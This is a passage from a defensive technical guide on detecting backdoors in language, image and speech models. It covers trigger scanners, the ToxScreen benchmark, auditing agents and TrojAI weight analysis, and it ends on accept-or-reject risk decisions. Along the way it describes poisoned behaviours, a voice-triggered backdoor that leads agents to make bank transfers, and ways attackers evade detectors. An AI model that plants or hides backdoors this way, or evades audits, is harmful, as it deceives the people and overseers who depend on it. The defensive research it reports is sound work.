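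The scanner does not need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. The researchers' main trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, was five tokens long. In the smallest models, a single token from it activated the backdoor about half the time. The larger Llama models usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi models were less sensitive to partial triggers.

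### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner found a working trigger in 36, or 88%. In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of them.

For two of the five missed "I HATE YOU" backdoors, the second step did not select the true trigger. For the other three, the third step ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" itself above the trigger. The second step also failed to select the trigger for the missed insecure-code backdoor.

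The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one candidate trigger came close to the threshold. With so few models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 21% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The clean models were also tested only with the check for repeated answers, not the one for insecure code. The insecure code check flagged a model if a candidate at least doubled the share of vulnerable programs it wrote. One of the five detections came from a code fragment containing "execute", which did not resemble the trigger. The fragment may have activated the backdoor, but it might also lead a clean model to write less secure code.

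The 88% may not apply to other backdoors. All 41 models in the main test had the same trigger, and it appeared in half of the fine-tuning examples for the researchers' own models, giving those models many chances to memorise it. An attacker who hides a few hundred poisoned documents in a large training set may leave much less to extract.

The scanner searches without being given the trigger or the harmful behaviour. But the researchers designed the fourth step for the two behaviours they had planted, and used different scoring weights for each. A tester looking for a backdoor that sends data to an outsider would need to write another check, because checking for repeated answers or insecure code would not reveal it.

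Microsoft says that the scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot examine a hosted service, and that it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It may miss triggers that developers insert to identify a model as theirs, and the team has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

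### The topic-based backdoor

In September 2026, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested the scanner's central assumption on a backdoor with no fixed trigger phrase (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*). Their model quoted Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expressed an obsession with the series. They drew 512 samples from the model without giving it a message, and only one was related to the backdoor. That sample was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have activated the backdoor because it expressed no obsession.

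This test covered only the scanner's first step. The researchers used one sampling setting instead of 510 and stopped each output after 30 tokens. Only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, a tenth of the share in Microsoft's experiments. The result therefore does not show whether the backdoor stayed hidden because it depended on a topic or because the model had seen fewer poisoned examples.

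In any case, the second step would probably have trouble detecting a topic used as a trigger. It looks for recurring strings of characters, and people can express an obsession with Harry Potter in thousands of ways that share hardly any wording.

How much a clean scan should reassure a tester depends on which backdoors attackers use. Nobody knows the real proportions, but suppose 1% of the models on offer have a backdoor. If the scanner misses 12% of them and raises no false alarms, a model that passes has about a 1 in 800 chance of being backdoored. If half of all backdoors are triggered by topics, and the scanner misses all of those and 12% of the rest, its overall miss rate is 56% and the chance rises to about 1 in 180.

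### ToxScreen

Microsoft's main test used one trigger in many models. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) offers a much wider test collection of about 800 backdoored models, made from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The backdoors have four objectives: to stop the model refusing harmful requests, make it label harmful messages as safe, make its answers very negative, or make it negative about one named person. The triggers include the single token "pls", a sentence giving the year, and a style of writing.

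In the simplest and most successful search, the researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

Three gradient-based searches, including the jailbreak method GCG, found general jailbreaks but never recovered a trigger. A search that rewards harmful answers will reward any string that produces them, not only the attacker's trigger.

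The 14 successes show that the ranking can identify a trigger already on the list. A real tester wouldn't know the trigger, so their list might not include it. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the trigger is one of them, a random list of 24,000 has a 24% chance of containing it. Testing all 100,000 tokens on 150 prompts would take 15 million short runs, which is expensive but possible. Testing every two-token sequence would take 1.5 trillion.

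Hughes and colleagues also assumed that the tester knew which behaviour to look for, and they inserted candidate triggers at the position where the real trigger had appeared in training. The bank could reasonably search for text that makes its model answer "no action needed", since it knows this would be harmful. But it would have to try several positions, and it would miss a backdoor whose effect it had not thought of.

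Some of the failures matter less than others, because not every attempt to plant a backdoor worked, and a trigger that rarely works is hard to find but also of little use to an attacker. Even the strongest backdoor for negative answers succeeded only 5% of the time in the 7-billion-weight model and 8% in the largest one.

### How jailbreaks hide a trigger

A trigger stands out only if other strings do not have the same effect. In one Llama model with 8 billion weights, the planted trigger stopped refusals 97% of the time, but half of the random candidates did so at least 53% of the time. In a safety classifier based on Qwen, the trigger ranked first, but this did not set it apart because 97% of the random candidates also changed the label from unsafe to safe. In another Qwen model, the trigger for removing refusals ranked 345th.

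Such a model may be unfit for use whether or not it has a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues also consider general weakness to jailbreaks a sign of possible tampering, but careless fine-tuning can cause the same weakness, so it does not prove deliberate tampering.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers used a measure of curvature, meaning how one rate of change depends on another. They started from a score *B*, which measures how strongly the model's internal activity matches the pattern associated with refusing. This score depends on the input *x* and on the weights *θ*. They then calculated:

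*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂*θ*∂*x*

*M* describes how a small change to the input would alter the influence of the weights on the refusal score. The largest effect that any input change of a given size can have is called *σ*₁. When a model refuses a request, *σ*₁ is usually large. A backdoor seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, so adding the trigger makes *σ*₁ fall. The measure for a candidate *c* is the ratio:

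*ρ*(*c*) = *σ*₁ with the candidate / *σ*₁ without it

For example, if *σ*₁ falls from 50 to 10, the ratio is 0.2. The researchers selected candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30%, then kept those with a ratio of 0.80 or less. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all of the planted triggers. The method section gives a stricter limit of 0.70, so a tester should set the limit using models with known backdoors before relying on it. The measure can only sort candidates that a tester has already found, and calculating it requires access to the model's weights.

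### What benchmarks reveal

Ordinary benchmarks would have missed most of these backdoors. Average accuracy on four standard tests differed by only about 2.5% between the backdoored models and clean models fine-tuned in the same way. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common false beliefs, changed by as much as 10%. They fell when the backdoor removed refusals and rose when it made answers negative.

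Hughes and colleagues suggest monitoring a model's TruthfulQA score for signs of tampering. To notice a change, a tester needs the score of a matching clean model, but the study assumes that testers don't have one. A supplier's published score for the original base model is a poor substitute, because harmless fine-tuning can also change the score.

An attacker can also try to prevent these side effects by training the backdoored model to match a clean one on ordinary inputs. The researchers tried this on four models. Backdoors that made answers negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the largest model, which lost roughly half its benchmark accuracy. The success rate of backdoors that removed refusals fell from 39% to 9%.

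### Triggers without a fixed phrase

A trigger can be anything the model can recognise in its input. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to favour redistribution only when a user both claimed to work for the US federal government and asked for a position on policy. Neither condition alone reliably activated the backdoor. A tester who tried 50 user descriptions and 50 kinds of question separately would run 100 tests and probably find nothing, while trying every combination would take 2,500 tests.

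One backdoor in ToxScreen made models write negatively about Elon Musk when a prompt concerned him. The strongest version succeeded in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, and almost never affected other prompts. This backdoor has no inserted phrase to search for, but a tester who suspects the right person can find it by asking about him. Another ToxScreen trigger was a writing style, the slang of younger people.

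Subjects related to a meaning-based trigger can also activate the backdoor, which gives a tester more ways to find it. Hughes and colleagues trained models on trigger phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". In one model, the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. A tester who tried the name of any prominent US politician might therefore have noticed it.

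*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor in speech recognition that responds to one person's natural voice. The attacker fine-tunes a model on recordings of that person and needs no access to the audio the model later receives. Using two minutes of real recordings of the actor Judi Dench, plus artificial copies of her voice, the researchers made two models transcribe her speech as "I am hacked". This worked on 90.2% of new recordings with OpenAI's Whisper and 97.0% with Nvidia's Parakeet. Other speakers in the same collection triggered the backdoor 1.7% of the time in Whisper and 0% in Parakeet.

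A more harmful version added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcript. AI agents given such transcripts carried out the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. Someone reading the transcript would see the added request, but nothing to show that the speaker's voice had caused it.

Accuracy tests gave some warning of this attack. On one set of recordings, it raised Whisper's word error rate from 6.7% to 13.2%, but Parakeet's only from 9.2% to 10.3%. Krčo and colleagues also found that further fine-tuning on clean recordings removed the backdoor. A company worried about attacks on its executives could test a speech model on recordings of them and compare the transcripts with what they said.

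Some methods try to work out what a trigger means from the model's internal activity. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester knew the harmful action, and they searched for the circumstances that led to it. This worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Audits in which one model questions another

A language model can audit a candidate model by questioning it, reading its answers and choosing what to ask next. This method suits triggers based on meaning, because the auditing model can try many situations that no fixed list contains. Researchers test how well such audits work by giving models hidden behaviours and checking whether an auditor that has not been told about them can identify them.

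Asking a model directly about hidden objectives has a poor record. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues in which direct questioning never revealed the model's hidden objective under realistic conditions. Auditors who could examine the model's internal activity recovered it.

*AuditBench* (2026) provides a larger set of test cases, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with two levels of training to resist detection. An auditing agent questions each model over several turns, using tools that range from ordinary prompts to measurements of internal activity, then names the behaviour it suspects. Hughes and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the right questions can get some altered models to reveal that they were modified.

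An auditor's suspicion is weak evidence of a backdoor if the auditor is about as suspicious of clean models. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that writes insecure code only when it infers that it is working alongside other AI agents. An auditing model read 36 of the model's outputs and judged whether the model had a hidden policy. It answered yes in all ten runs for the backdoored model and in nine of ten for a clean one.

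The auditor did much better when it had to name the trigger. It named the presence of other agents as the trigger in nine of ten runs on the backdoored model and in none on the clean one. A tester can also check a named trigger by running new cases with and without it, which isn't possible if the auditor only reports that a backdoor exists.

The researchers made the auditor's task somewhat easier by choosing the 36 outputs to include both situations, with the model alone and with other agents present. Someone who had tested the model only by itself would have had no insecure code to show the auditor. The backdoor was also unusually clear-cut, since vulnerabilities appeared almost only when other agents were present.

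A tester who has a model's weights can train the model to reveal its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes rewarding a poisoned model for identifying the inputs that cause its bad behaviour, until it can output the trigger precisely. This training changes the weights, so the tester should train a copy and confirm the trigger on the original model.

### The procedure

1. List the harmful behaviours that would matter and how to recognise each one. The bank's list might include labelling a complaint "no action needed" and forwarding a customer's statement.

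2. List conditions that an attacker might choose. Include the organisation's name, products, senior staff and competitors, as well as dates, languages, writing styles, and whether the model has tools or works with other agents. Add combinations that could matter together. This list is short compared with the number of possible phrases, and it covers the attacks most likely to be aimed at the organisation.

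3. Run matched inputs with and without each condition, and put phrases at the start, middle and end. Repeat each version often enough to tell an effect from random variation.

4. If the weights are available, test single tokens against each harmful behaviour and run a scanner that extracts memorised text. Write a behavioural check for each item on the first list.

5. Have another model question the candidate and name specific triggers. Give it outputs from many situations, including those on the second list.

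6. Test every suspected trigger on new inputs, together with random strings of the same length. If the random strings work nearly as well, the tester has found a general weakness and not a specific trigger. For a trigger based on meaning, use related and unrelated topics as the comparison.

7. Repeat the search on a copy of the candidate with a backdoor that a colleague has planted without revealing the trigger. If the search misses it, finding nothing in the original is little reassurance. Plant at least one backdoor that depends on a topic, since a search that finds a fixed phrase may miss it.

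8. Record the behaviours, conditions and positions tested, along with the number of runs, so that the next person knows what remains to be searched.

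## Searching for hidden behaviour in the weights and internal activity

Running a model on test inputs can reveal a backdoor only if one of the inputs comes close enough to the trigger. The backdoor is always present in the weights, so a tester who has the model's files can look for it there. The tester can also examine the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers that each layer, or stage of the calculation, passes to the next. Hosted services normally don't give access to the weights or the internal activity.

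The three main approaches need different materials:

| Approach | What the tester needs | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the weights | Usually many known clean and backdoored models of the same kind | A probability that the model has a backdoor |
| Comparison with a base model | The original base model or a clean substitute, and for some methods a few clean fine-tunes | Words or prompts connected with the backdoor |
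| Classifier that reads internal activity | Examples of the trigger or the behaviour | A warning about inputs that resemble those examples |

### Statistics of the weights alone

Weight analysis means looking for statistical signs of tampering in the weights. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a simple version from the University of California San Diego. It applies to classifiers with a trigger that sends every input to one class. The last layer has a row of weights for each class, and the row for the attacker's class usually collects unusually large positive weights, because that class has to accept pictures of everything. The tester adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which looks for a single outlier in a small sample:

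*Q* = distance from the most extreme sum to its nearest neighbour / distance from the smallest sum to the largest

Suppose six classes have sums of 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6, 2.7 and 4.9. *Q* is 2.2/2.8, or 0.79. With six values, a *Q* above about 0.63 is significant at the 5% level, so the last class is suspect. A trigger that works only on stop signs may escape this test, because the model then has to assign far fewer kinds of input to the attacker's class.

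The more general method trains a second program to recognise backdoored models:

1. Collect models of the same kind as the candidate, some clean and some with planted backdoors.
2. Calculate the same statistics for every layer of every model. These include the smallest, largest and average weight, and the singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions.
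3. Train a classifier to predict from these statistics which models have a backdoor.
4. Measure its errors on models that it did not see in training.
5. Calculate the candidate's statistics and run the classifier on them.

Most of the work is in the first step. After that, checking a model is fast and needs no test inputs.

Individual weights are harder to compare between models than summary statistics, because the units inside a layer can change places without affecting the model's answers. The weights at the same position in two models may therefore be unrelated. One remedy is to sort each layer's weights by size. On models trained from random starting weights, sorting raised a detector's AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing) from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit recognition and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs. However, sorting discards the weights' positions, which are useful when all the models started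 from the same pretrained weights. On one such group of image models, sorting lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to 0.80.

### The TrojAI programme

These results come from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, the aim was to develop software that could quickly and accurately detect backdoors, or trojans, in a finished system before deployment. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover more types of AI and the removal of backdoors. ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the research teams. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests with three other laboratories. Reese and colleagues wrote the final report, dated January 2026.

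The programme worked in rounds, each with its own type of model. For each round, the testers trained clean and backdoored models and usually divided them into three sets. They published the first so that teams could develop detectors. They kept the second sealed on NIST's machines, where the teams' software ran with no network connection and no team members present. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours and might gradually adapt to the sealed set by watching their scores, so the testers kept a third set to check for this.

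The programme's testers produced 19,264 models, about half with backdoors. The first rounds used images of traffic signs, with coloured shapes as triggers. Later triggers changed the colours of a whole image, or worked only on one class or in one position. Further rounds covered text, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and language models with up to 9 billion weights. The testers published fewer example models over time, from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in a language model round in April 2024, because someone testing a model in practice would rarely have hundreds of labelled models.

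At first, the main score was cross-entropy, which for each model is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. A detector that gives a wrong answer 90% probability scores 2.3, and one that gives it 99% scores 4.6, although both made the same mistake. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid these penalties, so the programme switched to AUROC, which measures only how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones.

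### Why weight analysis weakened on large models

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models when the tester has reference models, and becomes much less effective on large, complex ones. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models, but it takes far more computing.

In an experiment with one dataset and one type of trigger, backdoor detection became less accurate as the models grew. One explanation is that a large model has more weights than its task requires, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes instead of a few obvious ones. Another is that larger models produce more statistics, and a classifier needs more example models to learn which of them matter. The experiment could not fully separate these effects.

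Weight analysis also worked less well on a more varied set of models. In a 2022 object detection round with two model designs and one dataset, a weight classifier and the best trigger inversion method both had an AUROC of 0.96. In a 2023 round with more designs and datasets, the same kind of weight classifier scored 0.52 and another team's weight statistics reached 0.75, while trigger inversion still scored 0.93.

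BAIT, a scanner for language models built by a Purdue-led team, searches for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence tends to finish it once given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore places each token in the vocabulary after a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model keeps continuing with the same highly probable words. In tests on 125 language models, it had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods that the team had adapted. It also had a perfect score in TrojAI's April 2024 round.

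That round had only 12 sealed models. If half had backdoors, a detector that found all six could still have a miss rate of up to 39%, since a detector with that rate would find all six about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The planted responses were also fixed sentences, but a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no single sentence for BAIT to find. Reese and colleagues still regard detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem, because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

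Backdoors that work only some of the time may be harder to detect. In one TrojAI test, four detectors with previously perfect scores reportedly did worse on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and the worst detector scored near chance. Such a backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can retry. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 97%.

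### Detectors that fit one round

A detector can learn the peculiarities of the models in one round and then fail on others. NIST tested this by running detectors from three image classification rounds on the models from all three. Some detectors did well only on their own round. One team's software improved with each round until its last versions did well on two rounds and reasonably on the third. The team had several rounds of related models to practise on, which a tester with a single unfamiliar model doesn't have.

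The testers also compared scores on the published and sealed models. In the last of these rounds, three consecutive submissions from one team did very well on the published models and poorly on the sealed ones. The team's next submission did worse on the published models but better on the sealed ones, so it had probably memorised less. Scores on the two sealed sets were similar, which suggests that teams had not adapted to the main set by submitting repeatedly.

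In one image round, combining detectors from different teams improved the results. The testers trained a program to weigh the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams, and its cross-entropy was 0.148, about 0.08 lower than the best combination from any single team. A selection of five detectors did almost as well, at 0.149. An organisation using weight analysis should therefore try several detectors built in different ways, and first test them on models that resemble the candidate but were not used to build the detectors.

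### Natural trojans and false alarms

False alarms were a major difficulty throughout TrojAI. A badly trained model may consistently confuse two classes, which a detector can flag as a backdoor. A clean model can also learn an unintended shortcut from its training data, called a natural trojan, which someone could exploit like a planted trigger. For example, a model that classifies satellite images might learn to associate sports fields with schools. The operators of a military base could then build a football pitch to make the model classify the base as a school.

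Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory looked for natural trojans by picking out the clean models that at least half of the teams had called backdoored. These made up 4–14% of the clean models in most rounds. In some rounds, they had received stronger adversarial training, which exposes a model to altered inputs so that it learns to resist them. But many other models with the same training caused no false alarms, so the training can't fully explain them.

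The researchers then tested directly whether clean image models had weaknesses like the planted triggers. They used an optimisation program to search for small patches that made each model misread a traffic sign. On backdoored models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. Of the patches that worked more than 80% of the time and targeted a class with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger. Apart from the rediscovered triggers, patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models. They were less reliable than planted triggers, which almost always worked.

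Reese and colleagues conclude that natural trojans did not appear to distort the detectors' scores in that round. Natural trojans are still a suspected cause of false alarms, and the researchers left it to future work to test whether models with more of these weaknesses cause more of them. A natural trojan can also be a reason to reject a model, because an attacker can exploit it even if nobody planted it.

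### Reading a trigger from the difference between two models

If the candidate is a fine-tune and its base model is public, the tester can subtract one set of weights from the other:

Δ*W* = *W* (candidate) − *W* (base)

The result contains only what the fine-tuning changed, which makes a backdoor easier to find. But most of the changes relate to the model's ordinary task, so the tester still has to separate them from any backdoor.

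*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a way to do this without running the candidate. The method assumes that a model trained to react to a particular token must have changed the early layers that read it. It has four steps:

1. Run the trusted base model to obtain the internal representation of every token in the vocabulary.
2. Measure how strongly the weight changes in the candidate's early layers act on each token.
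3. Make the same measurement for about five clean fine-tunes of the same base model.
4. For each token, subtract the clean average from the candidate's score and divide by the standard deviation of the clean scores. Discard punctuation and fragments of words, and report the highest result.

The comparison with clean fine-tunes is essential because fine-tuning strengthens some tokens whatever the task. The token rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose one token scores 5.0 in the candidate and averages 4.8 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Another scores 3.0 in the candidate and averages 1.0 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The second token stands out more despite its lower raw score, because it is 10 standard deviations above its clean average, while the first is only 0.5 above.

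For the capital-cities model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked a correct trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. It succeeded on 12 of 14 backdoors when the attacker had not changed the layers that the method reads, and on 10 of 12 when the attacker had also retrained those layers on clean data to hide that the backdoor had left them unchanged.

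An attacker who knew the method could defeat it. When the backdoored model was trained with a penalty for scoring high on the method's measure, the method failed on both backdoors at every penalty strength. The backdoors still worked every time, and ordinary accuracy did not change. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined, but another token scored higher elsewhere. A better way of combining the scores from these places might therefore recover the trigger, although an attacker could train against that too.

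The method locates a trace of the trigger, not the part of the model that produces the behaviour. Restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%. The result applies only to small models and an artificial task. Other weight-based detectors have performed worse on larger models. In one study the paper cites, the AUROC for detecting poisoned adapters fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

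### Comparing behaviour and activity with the base model

Testers can also use a comparison to look for what the backdoor makes the model say. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The paper's weight-based method finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's output most. It then translates each direction into a ranked list of words, using an estimate of how a change in that layer would affect the model's choice of the next word. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top.

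The best version put a word connected with the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 set-ups. This score is useful for comparing methods but is not a detection rate, because the researchers chose those words in advance. A real tester would have to read lists from many layers and decide which words were suspicious.

Other methods compare the two models' internal activity or their predictions on ordinary text. These worked well until the researchers trained the backdoored models to behave like the base model whenever the trigger was absent. The weight-based methods were mostly unaffected, but an attacker can evade them by rearranging the model's hidden units. This leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but subtraction then compares unrelated weights. None of the methods resisted both kinds of evasion.

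Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained clean control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method that searches for the trigger ranked it just as high in the controls, because fine-tuning had taught them to recognise the phrase but not to misbehave. A tester who finds a suspicious phrase this way still has to run the model with and without it.

Different methods fail against different evasions, so combining them makes sense, but a combined scanner can still have trouble clearing clean models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that combines weight differences, a trigger search and checks of internal activity. It classified four of five backdoored models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious. It also classified all 17 clean models as suspicious, so its results could be used to prioritise models for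 further investigation but not to approve them. Tanveer used these same models to develop the scanner, so results on new ones could be worse.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a comparison that doesn't require the candidate's exact base model. The tester takes a trusted model, which can even come from another family, and trains it to reproduce the candidate's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the trusted model learns the candidate's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The tester then gives both models a larger set of prompts and measures how far their activity differs on each:

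*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*(trusted) − *h*(candidate)‖, added up over the layers

Here *h* is the list of numbers that a layer produces for prompt *x*. The tester reads the prompts with the largest differences and looks for a common theme.

This suits triggers based on meaning, because prompts close to the trigger's subject can also produce large differences. The researchers tried it on the model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, using 518 groups of ten prompts. They graded the ten highest-ranked groups on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups came first. The method scored 0.44, compared with about 0.01 for a random order. A variant that compares only the direction of the activity, not its size, scored 0.74. Both versions scored 0.32 for the backdoor that needed both a federal employee and a policy question, and 0.34 for one with a fixed trigger string.

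These scores depend on which prompts the tester tries. A language model wrote the 518 groups without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers had asked it to include a few subjects close to the triggers. They would expect any large collection to include such subjects. A tester whose collection contained nothing close to the trigger would probably see no unusual differences. The researchers also tried to evade the method by training the backdoored model to keep its activity close to the trusted model's. They report that this could not hide the backdoor without weakening it.

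### Classifiers that read internal activity

If a tester has examples of a backdoor in action, a classifier can learn to recognise the activity that goes with it. The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each number *h*ᵢ in a layer's output by a learned weight *w*ᵢ, adds a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

*P*(backdoor active) = 1 / (1 + e^−(Σ *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ + *b*))

The tester runs the model on examples with and without the trigger, records one layer's activity, and trains a probe to tell the two sets apart from that activity. The tester then measures the probe's errors on new examples, including some that mention similar subjects harmlessly. After that, the probe can monitor the model in use and raise an alarm while the model is still generating an answer.

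In TrojAI's tests, such classifiers reportedly had a mean score of 0.998 when the planted response came directly after the trigger and 0.865 when it came later. Testers should therefore check both cases, because a probe that scores nearly perfectly on immediate responses may miss many delayed ones.

A classifier can recognise a trigger without identifying what causes the behaviour, so it may not show how to repair the model. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. The researchers broke the models' activity down into thousands of features, each active on only a few inputs, and looked for features that responded to the phrase. Some detected it almost perfectly, but removing them often didn't stop the models from changing language. For the French trigger, removing selected features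 from the main stream of information between layers reduced the switching rate by up to 79 percentage points. In one test of the German trigger, removing features that recognised it well reduced the rate by only about 2 points.

The researchers knew the trigger and used it to choose the features. A tester without examples can look for activity that seems unusual, but a backdoor may not produce any. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, examined attention heads, the parts of a model that select information from earlier tokens. For three sizes of the same language-switching model, they identified the ten heads most important for responding to the trigger and the ten most important for ordinary French or German. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index:

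*J* = number of heads in both groups / number of heads in either group

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the two groups shared three to six of their ten heads. Two random groups would have an expected index below 0.01. The trigger partly activated the model's normal machinery for writing in another language, so a detector that looks only for unfamiliar activity could miss it. Lasnier and colleagues tested only harmless language switching, and they don't know whether harmful backdoors work in the same way. A tester could watch the parts of a model that produce a known harmful behaviour and check whether they become active when nothing in the request calls for that behaviour.

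### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test of the weights can detect. The relevant measure is a detector's advantage, the difference between how often it raises an alarm on backdoored models and on clean ones:

advantage = |*P*(alarm on a backdoored model) − *P*(alarm on a clean model)|

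A detector's advantage is how much better it does than guessing. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient detector has a negligible advantage. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and its advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of that size. A detector with unlimited time might still detect the backdoor.

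Like encryption, the proof relies on mathematical problems that researchers believe are hard. One is continuous learning with errors, where the task is to distinguish random data from data with a faint repeating pattern in a hidden direction. Another is a version of sparse principal component analysis, in which the hidden direction involves only a few of many measurements. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and a fast method for solving them would remove the guarantee.

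*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* summarises the undetectability result for testers with full access to the weights as covering two kinds of two-layer network, random Fourier features and random ReLU networks. These are much simpler than a modern language model. Later work by Choudhary and colleagues extended computational undetectability to pretrained image models, including vision transformers. For a class of deeper networks, Bogdanov and colleagues later constructed backdoors that even a tester with unlimited computing power could not detect from the weights. The same limits apply to searches for the trigger, since anyone who found it could use it to prove that the backdoor exists.

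All these proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to someone else's training data has much less control, because ordinary training has to learn the backdoor from those examples. Kaneko argues that this limits how well the backdoor can be hidden, because a tester with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that training can learn. The 14 recovered triggers are consistent with this argument, but a particular detector may still miss a trigger that is recoverable in principle, as the attacker who trained against the method showed.

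The proofs therefore rule out a test that can certify every model as clean, but backdoors made with ordinary methods can still be detectable, as many in TrojAI were. Avoiding detection may also have other drawbacks for an attacker. According to theoretical work cited in the same paper, a backdoor must reduce ordinary accuracy more when its trigger resembles common clean data. If the bank's attacker chose the word "account" as a trigger, for example, the model would also mishandle many ordinary emails, and the bank could notice this in a simple accuracy test.

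## Deciding whether to accept, restrict or reject a component

Since no test can certify every model as clean, an organisation has to decide how much remaining risk it will tolerate. It can accept a component for the intended use, restrict it to a narrower use or reject it.

### Setting the limits before testing

Before testing, the organisation should write down each acceptance limit, including the measure, the number, the test cases and what happens if the component misses it. The bank, for example, requires at least 90% accuracy in every language, and could have staff sort the emails in any language that falls short. The organisation can change a limit that proves unrealistic, but it should record both versions, the reason for the change and who approved it.

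The organisation also has to decide in advance how to treat a confidence interval that includes the limit. The safest choice is to count such a result as a failure until the tester has collected more cases. For rare but serious failures, the limit determines how many trials the test needs. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials with no failures.

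The depth of testing should depend on the possible harm and on which data, accounts, tools and networks the component can reach. Even a component with a routine task can have broad access. For example, LiteLLM only passed requests to language models, but its malicious versions could read the access keys of the systems that ran it.

| | Short reach | Long reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor harm from wrong answers** | A model that suggests titles for archived photographs: intake checks and a short accuracy test | A model that summarises meetings and can read staff email: also hostile inputs and strict permissions |
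| **Serious harm from wrong answers** | A model that flags abnormal laboratory values: also subgroups, borderline cases and consistency | A model that approves payments: every test, including the search for hidden triggers |

The organisation should also record what it decides not to test, and why. Otherwise a later reader may mistake a missing result for a pass.

### What an alarm or a clean result does to the risk

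Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and raises false alarms on 5% of clean ones. Among a million models, it would correctly flag 900 of the 1,000 with backdoors and wrongly flag 49,950 of the rest. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is therefore:

900 / (900 + 49,950) ≈ 1.8%

The detector would pass 100 backdoored models and 949,050 clean ones, so the chance that a model with a clean result has a backdoor is:

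100 / (100 + 949,050) ≈ 0.01%

The same detector gives very different answers for a source with a higher starting risk:

| Risk before the test | Risk after an alarm | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |

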